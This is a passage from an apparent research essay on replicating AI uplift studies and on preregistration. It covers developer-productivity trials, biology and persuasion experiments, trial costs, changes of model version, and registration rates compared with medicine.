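Suppose AI cuts completion time by 40% on the tasks that developers hold back and by 5% on the tasks they submit. If they hold back 30% of their tasks, and all tasks take equally long without AI, the true saving is 15.5%. The study's estimate would average 5%, and including more tasks would narrow the interval around 5% without moving it closer to 15.5%.

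METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup. This is plausible, and it makes the shift since the first study harder to dismiss as a product of selection. It does not show how large the speedup is. The developers who rely most on AI may gain the most from it, but they may also overestimate their gains, as the original 16 developers did.

METR is considering several new designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back and let another team repeat the study exactly, but the work would be less realistic. Becker and colleagues cite time savings of 56% and 21% in earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks, and they chose real tasks partly because they doubted that those results would carry over. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but it expects this to put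 off even more developers and reduce power. Shorter, better-paid experiments seem the most promising, because they address the refusals directly and can still use real work.

### A different task is a different question

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a null result. The two studies used different tasks, so the null result is not a failed replication of the gain, and both results could replicate.

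The difference between them is also slightly smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The fourfold gain and its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 are odds ratios. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Converted to a ratio of accuracies with a 5% starting point, the interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory trial's interval, which extends up to 2.62.

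Results varied widely even within the computer-based study. Zhang and colleagues used eight benchmarks, including these three.

| Benchmark | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

AI access raised the average score more than fivefold on one benchmark but did not raise it on another, Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices gained nothing on the second because everyone received the key scientific article, so no one had to search for it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. For uplift research, the choice of task may matter more than the choice of site, and a multi-site trial with a single task would miss differences between tasks.

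The computer-based study still needs a true replication, because its sample was smaller than the number of answers suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight benchmarks. As with METR's developers, many answers from a few people give little information about how much novices differ. A second team could give the same questions to 100 new people, randomly assigned to work with or without the same models. The replication would fail if the AI group did no better.

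### Personalised persuasion

Persuasion studies are much easier to repeat, since thousands of people can take part online in a few minutes each. One early claim was that AI would be especially persuasive if it tailored its messages to the reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) reported that personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones. Their 1,788 participants were spread over seven sub-studies, so each had only about 255 on average.

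*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) extended the idea to debates, with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a human. Testing whether the personal information made the difference requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it, because one significant result and one nonsignificant result can easily come from similar effects.

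Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored and untailored political messages from GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Among 8,587 participants, the messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect, but the way developers trained and instructed the models mattered much more.

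The claim that AI can change people's minds has therefore held up well, but the estimated effect of personalisation has shrunk and is now small. The teams tailored messages to different characteristics and measured different outcomes, so these studies were not exact repeats. More intrusive personalisation might still work better.

Sample size explains why the early results could be so misleading. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and tailoring shifts them by one point. With 125 people per arm, an observed difference would be statistically significant only if it were at least six points. Detecting the true difference with 80% power would take about 9,800 people per arm, though measuring opinions beforehand can reduce that number considerably. Unlike laboratory researchers, persuasion researchers can recruit that many people.

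### What another laboratory trial would cost

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. In an article for METR giving a personal view, one team member argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The team member also estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create, so the trial was not unusually expensive for this field. AI companies could pool funds for further trials, or government institutes could run them.

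Splitting such a trial across five laboratories would improve the estimate of the general effect, but each site would need its own equipment, trained staff and ethics approval. Two or three sites may be a sensible compromise. Comparing their results could reveal a serious local problem, such as one team giving participants more help than another, but there would be too few sites to estimate precisely how much the effect varies between them (τ).

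Sharing materials would lower the cost of repeated and multi-site studies. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed common libraries of tasks that several organisations would contribute to. Teams that used the same tasks and scoring rules could pool their results, even if they ran their trials at different times.

The METR article proposes about two trials a year, which would cost roughly $3.8 million annually at the original price, and probably less once teams had experience. At that rate, four trials of 153 people would take two years and include 612 participants, close to the 640 that Hong and colleagues would have needed to detect a doubling of the success rate.

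Pooling trials makes sense only if they estimate a similar effect. If each new model helps participants more than the last, the pooled average will understate the uplift from the newest model, which matters most for decisions about safeguards. A series of such trials would be more useful for showing a trend, but each trial would need to be large enough to give a reasonably precise result on its own.

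### When the model has been replaced

Models can also change within a single trial. Claude Opus 4 came out when Zhang and colleagues were halfway through collecting data, and they gave participants access to it. Only 11% used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, though it was nominally the same model. The older version was no longer available.

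A change of model affects what a repeated study can show. If a second team uses the same model, tasks and kind of participants, a different result suggests that the first was partly luck or depended on local conditions. If the team uses a newer model and gets a different result, the first study may have been wrong, or the effect may have changed. Either could explain the difference between METR's two developer studies.

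The direction of the change can help show whether the original result was wrong. If a study finds no uplift and a repeat with a better model finds a large one, that is no reason to doubt the original study. The reverse is more suspicious, because better models should usually help at least as much. Even then, the uplift might have disappeared because the company strengthened the new model's safeguards or because the comparison group improved. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that people tested again six months later would perform differently simply because they were more familiar with AI.

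Whether a study with a new model counts as a replication also depends on the original claim. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet slows down experienced developers" is a claim about one model, so only a study of that model can replicate it. "The best AI tools available slow down experienced developers" covers later models, so a test with new tools can contradict it. Researchers should state in advance which kind of claim they are making. Otherwise they could defend a claim that failed to replicate by narrowing it afterwards.

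The best way to repeat a trial with a newer model is to include the old model too. One group would have only the internet, another the old model, and a third the new one. Comparing the old-model group with the internet-only group would test the earlier result, and comparing the two model groups would show whether the newer model helps more. A trial with only the new model could not separate these questions.

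This design needs an unchanged copy of the old model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that companies guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, possibly through secure access for researchers. For a twice-yearly series, the guarantee would have to last at least until the next trial. If a company will not agree, researchers could use a model with downloadable weights as the unchanged model, since they can run the same version for years.

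## How often are these remedies used?

Psychologists have promoted preregistration for more than a decade, but most still publish without it. Nobody appears to have measured how often uplift researchers use it, so the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields and from checking individual trials.

### Rates in psychology and computing

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology*, examined a random sample of articles published between 2014 and 2017. Of the 188 they could assess for preregistration, 5 (3%) had one and 10 (5%) were replication studies.

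Hardwicke and colleagues repeated the count for 2022 in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (2024). They found a preregistration for 7% of 200 empirical articles from all psychology journals, and for 14% of 200 from prominent ones. Chance could explain part of the rise from 3% in the earlier sample to 7%, because so few articles in either sample had a preregistration.

These figures are lower than general descriptions of the field suggest. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, write that preregistration has been widely adopted in experimental psychology, medicine and economics. That may be fair for experimental psychology, since the surveys by Hardwicke and colleagues also cover other kinds of research. Vaccaro calls the practice increasingly mainstream and notes that the Open Science Framework, a popular registry,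 holds more than 100,000 public registrations, but calculating a rate would also require the number of studies that could have been registered.

Computer scientists who study people often work with small samples. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) reviewed every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that the most common sample size was 12. A trial that splits 12 people into two equal arms has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. Twelve can be enough for the many CHI studies that are qualitative or have every participant try every version of a system, but it would be far too few for most uplift trials.

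Language researchers also use people to judge the quality of text that models write. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined a sample of these human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Many of the papers left out key details of how they ran the evaluation. Studies with larger samples tended to report slightly smaller effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

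AI developers compare models with human baselines, the scores of people who took the same test, to claim that a model matches or beats experts. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to compare people and models reliably. The STREAM reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues addresses part of this problem. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

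### Twelve studies of misuse and persuasion

The table lists nine biology studies, one cyber trial and two persuasion experiments. The biology studies come from a non-systematic 2026 literature search for work that compared people with and without a model. The other three are examples from earlier sections, included for comparison. The table therefore cannot show how often the whole field uses these remedies.

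Earlier sections did not cover two of the biology studies. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams plan an attack with or without a model. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

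"Not found" means that no such information turned up, not that none exists.

| Study | Participants | Sites | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 | One | Yes |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory biology | 10 | One | Not found |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology | 57 | Not found | Not found |
| Esvelt, predicting a biological threat | 12 | Not found | Not found |
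| Mouton, Lucas and Guest, attack planning | 36 | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI, attack planning with GPT-4 | 100 | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic, attack planning with Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic, virology with Claude Opus 4.5 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Anthropic, biology experts with Claude Mythos Preview | 33 | Not found | Not found |
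| RAND, hacking challenges | 157 | Not found | Not found |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | Online | Yes |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, political messages | 8,587 | Online | Yes |

Three of the 12 studies have a registration that readers can find, but only one of the nine biology studies does, and it is the largest of the nine. No registered report turned up among the 12, and no biology or cyber trial is known to have run at more than one site.

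A missing registration is weak evidence that a team had no plan, because researchers can keep entries on the main registries private and a company may keep its plan in an internal document. Some teams also used other safeguards. For example, the staff who collected data for Zhang and colleagues could not see the answers, except on two public benchmarks, and received no results until data collection had ended.

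That safeguard became important when participants found questions from both public benchmarks posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data early on one of them and collected more on the other benchmarks. It continued with the second public benchmark because few of its questions could be found, and asked participants not to look at the answers. This was a sensible response, and staff who have seen no results cannot easily time such a decision to favour one arm. A public plan would have let readers check what the team originally intended.

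Preregistration also matters less for some studies. Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that a pilot benefits from not fixing a rigid set of outcomes in advance, as long as researchers label it a pilot and limit their main claims to feasibility and lessons for the next version. The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues mostly fits this description, so they had little reason to preregister it.

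Esvelt wanted to know whether a model could help biologists recognise a catastrophic threat that was not yet public, so he had to finish before a forthcoming report on mirror bacteria revealed it. Ordinary journal review might have taken too long, but a sealed registration would have been quick and kept the subject secret.

An outside reviewer would probably have questioned how he divided his participants. Ten people used a model and two had only web search, which gives a standard error of about 0.77 standard deviations. Putting six in each group would have reduced it to 0.58 without recruiting anyone else.

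*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) aims to make such studies easier to compare. It notes that researchers differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they test and how they score plans. It divides the question of uplift into three parts: whether the participants fit a defined type of attacker, whether the scenarios cover the relevant threats, and whether model access significantly improves plans compared with public tools. It applies this framework in a large case study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in which expert graders did not know which group had written each plan.

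Researchers who use a shared framework have fewer definitions to choose themselves, but the framework cannot replace registration, because a team could still decide after seeing the data which participants qualified as non-experts or which scores mattered most.

### Why registration is rare

Wilder and Zhou report that machine-learning and AI conferences do not require preregistration, even for field experiments, and that the checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, one of the largest, does not mention it. Many journals in other fields do require it for field experiments. Both persuasion experiments in the table appeared in general science journals, where reviewers from the social sciences are likely to expect preregistration.

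Organisers have tried preregistration and reproducibility checks on a small scale. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 and a reproducibility challenge that has run since 2018, all of which attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences. They also report that many AI venues have no rules or guidance on sample size.

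Adding a round of review before data collection would be difficult at the current volume of papers. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, annual publications in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, from about 476,000 to 819,000, while those in psychology rose by 20%.

Machine learning also has a protection against flexible analysis. Researchers develop a model on one set of data and measure its performance on a separate **test set**, which they are supposed to use only once. A model that has merely picked up chance patterns in the first set should do worse on the second. Hofman and colleagues explain that this protection fails if researchers adjust the model after seeing the test results or choose the question because it gives an impressive score. They propose that researchers register a plan twice, before training the model and again before the final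 test.

A human trial usually has no test set. The team recruits everyone it can afford and analyses all of them, leaving no unused data to check the result. In principle, a team could set aside half its participants for confirmation. A trial with 110 people would then have about 27 per arm for its main test, and power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would fall from 74% to about 44%. Registering an analysis in advance gives similar protection without shrinking the sample. A researcher trained in machine learning might not see the need for it, because a test set provides that protection in their usual work.

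Training may matter too. Of the 16 uplift studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, 12 had subject experts on the team, but only eight had social scientists. A biologist or security specialist may never have learned how to write an analysis plan for an experiment with human participants. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the interviews do not show whether teams with social scientists register more often.

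Company trials face even less outside pressure. A journal editor can refuse an article that lacks a registration, but a company can publish a system card without anyone else's approval. Several of the biology studies in the table come from system cards or company reports, where the developer decides how much to disclose about its own trial.

Security is a good reason to keep some details out of a public registry, but not to skip registration, since a team can seal its entry.

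Hong and colleagues published detailed results on a sensitive subject after an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. The board also commented on the trial's design. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. The team says the funders had no authority over the design, but a board without them would be more clearly independent when a result might embarrass a funder.

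Preregistration also takes effort. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which people who had preregistered a study reported more stress and longer projects, but still recommended the practice on balance. Writing the plan adds little to a trial that lasts weeks and costs a large sum, but the extra days could matter more for a small internal test before a release.

### How medicine made registration a condition

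Many medical researchers did not use ClinicalTrials.gov until journals required them to register their trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said its members would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005, with a September deadline for trials already under way. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported that the number of trials in the registry rose by 73% between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714. The registry now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro.

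The journals' rule worked because medical researchers need to publish and the leading journals acted together. A 2007 US law then required most trials of drugs and medical devices to be registered, and many of them to report their results publicly. The law also applied to companies that had no interest in publishing.

These rules do not cover most uplift trials, because the journal editors define a clinical trial as one that tests an intervention's effect on health, and uplift trials test performance. A team can give 150 novices access to a chatbot in a biology laboratory without a legal duty to register the experiment.

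The habit has not spread through all of medical research either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that set out to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers in cancer biology. None of the original papers gave a protocol complete enough for an experiment to be repeated, and only 2% had open data. Researchers who test cancer drugs on patients have to register their trials, but those who study cancer in cells and animals usually do not. This suggests that formal requirements have done more to spread the habit than a general culture of openness has.

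Requirements also need enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite an audit of an economics journal that required authors to deposit their data. The audit found an entry for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had one.

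Proposals for preregistration in AI research differ in how much they would require. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams consider a mandate viable, but acknowledge that conferences and reviewers would have to agree to it. Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI models. Wilder and Zhou suggest that researchers running field experiments should only have to declare whether they preregistered, and that reviewers should treat unplanned analyses with more caution.

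The declaration is the easiest place to start. It would add one question to a form that authors already complete, and would not exclude pilots or other exploratory work. Anyone could then count the answers each year, which would provide the missing measurement. To be useful, the question should ask for a link to the plan or, if the plan is sealed, the name of someone who can confirm that it exists. Otherwise, a vague plan written just before the analysis would count the same as a detailed one.

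Conference rules would still miss trials that appear only in system cards. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models. The New York and California laws require public reporting, but readers of a report cannot tell which outcomes the company had planned to measure unless the company registered the evaluation beforehand. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to register in advance any human trial they intend to use as evidence of safety.

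Ethics committees could help in the meantime. Both laboratory teams in the table obtained ethics approval before starting, and a committee could ask for a registration number before approving a study, as it might for a drug trial. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that US research without federal funding may not legally need ethics review. A developer that pays for its own trial could therefore avoid this check too, unless it chose to submit the study or a law required it to.
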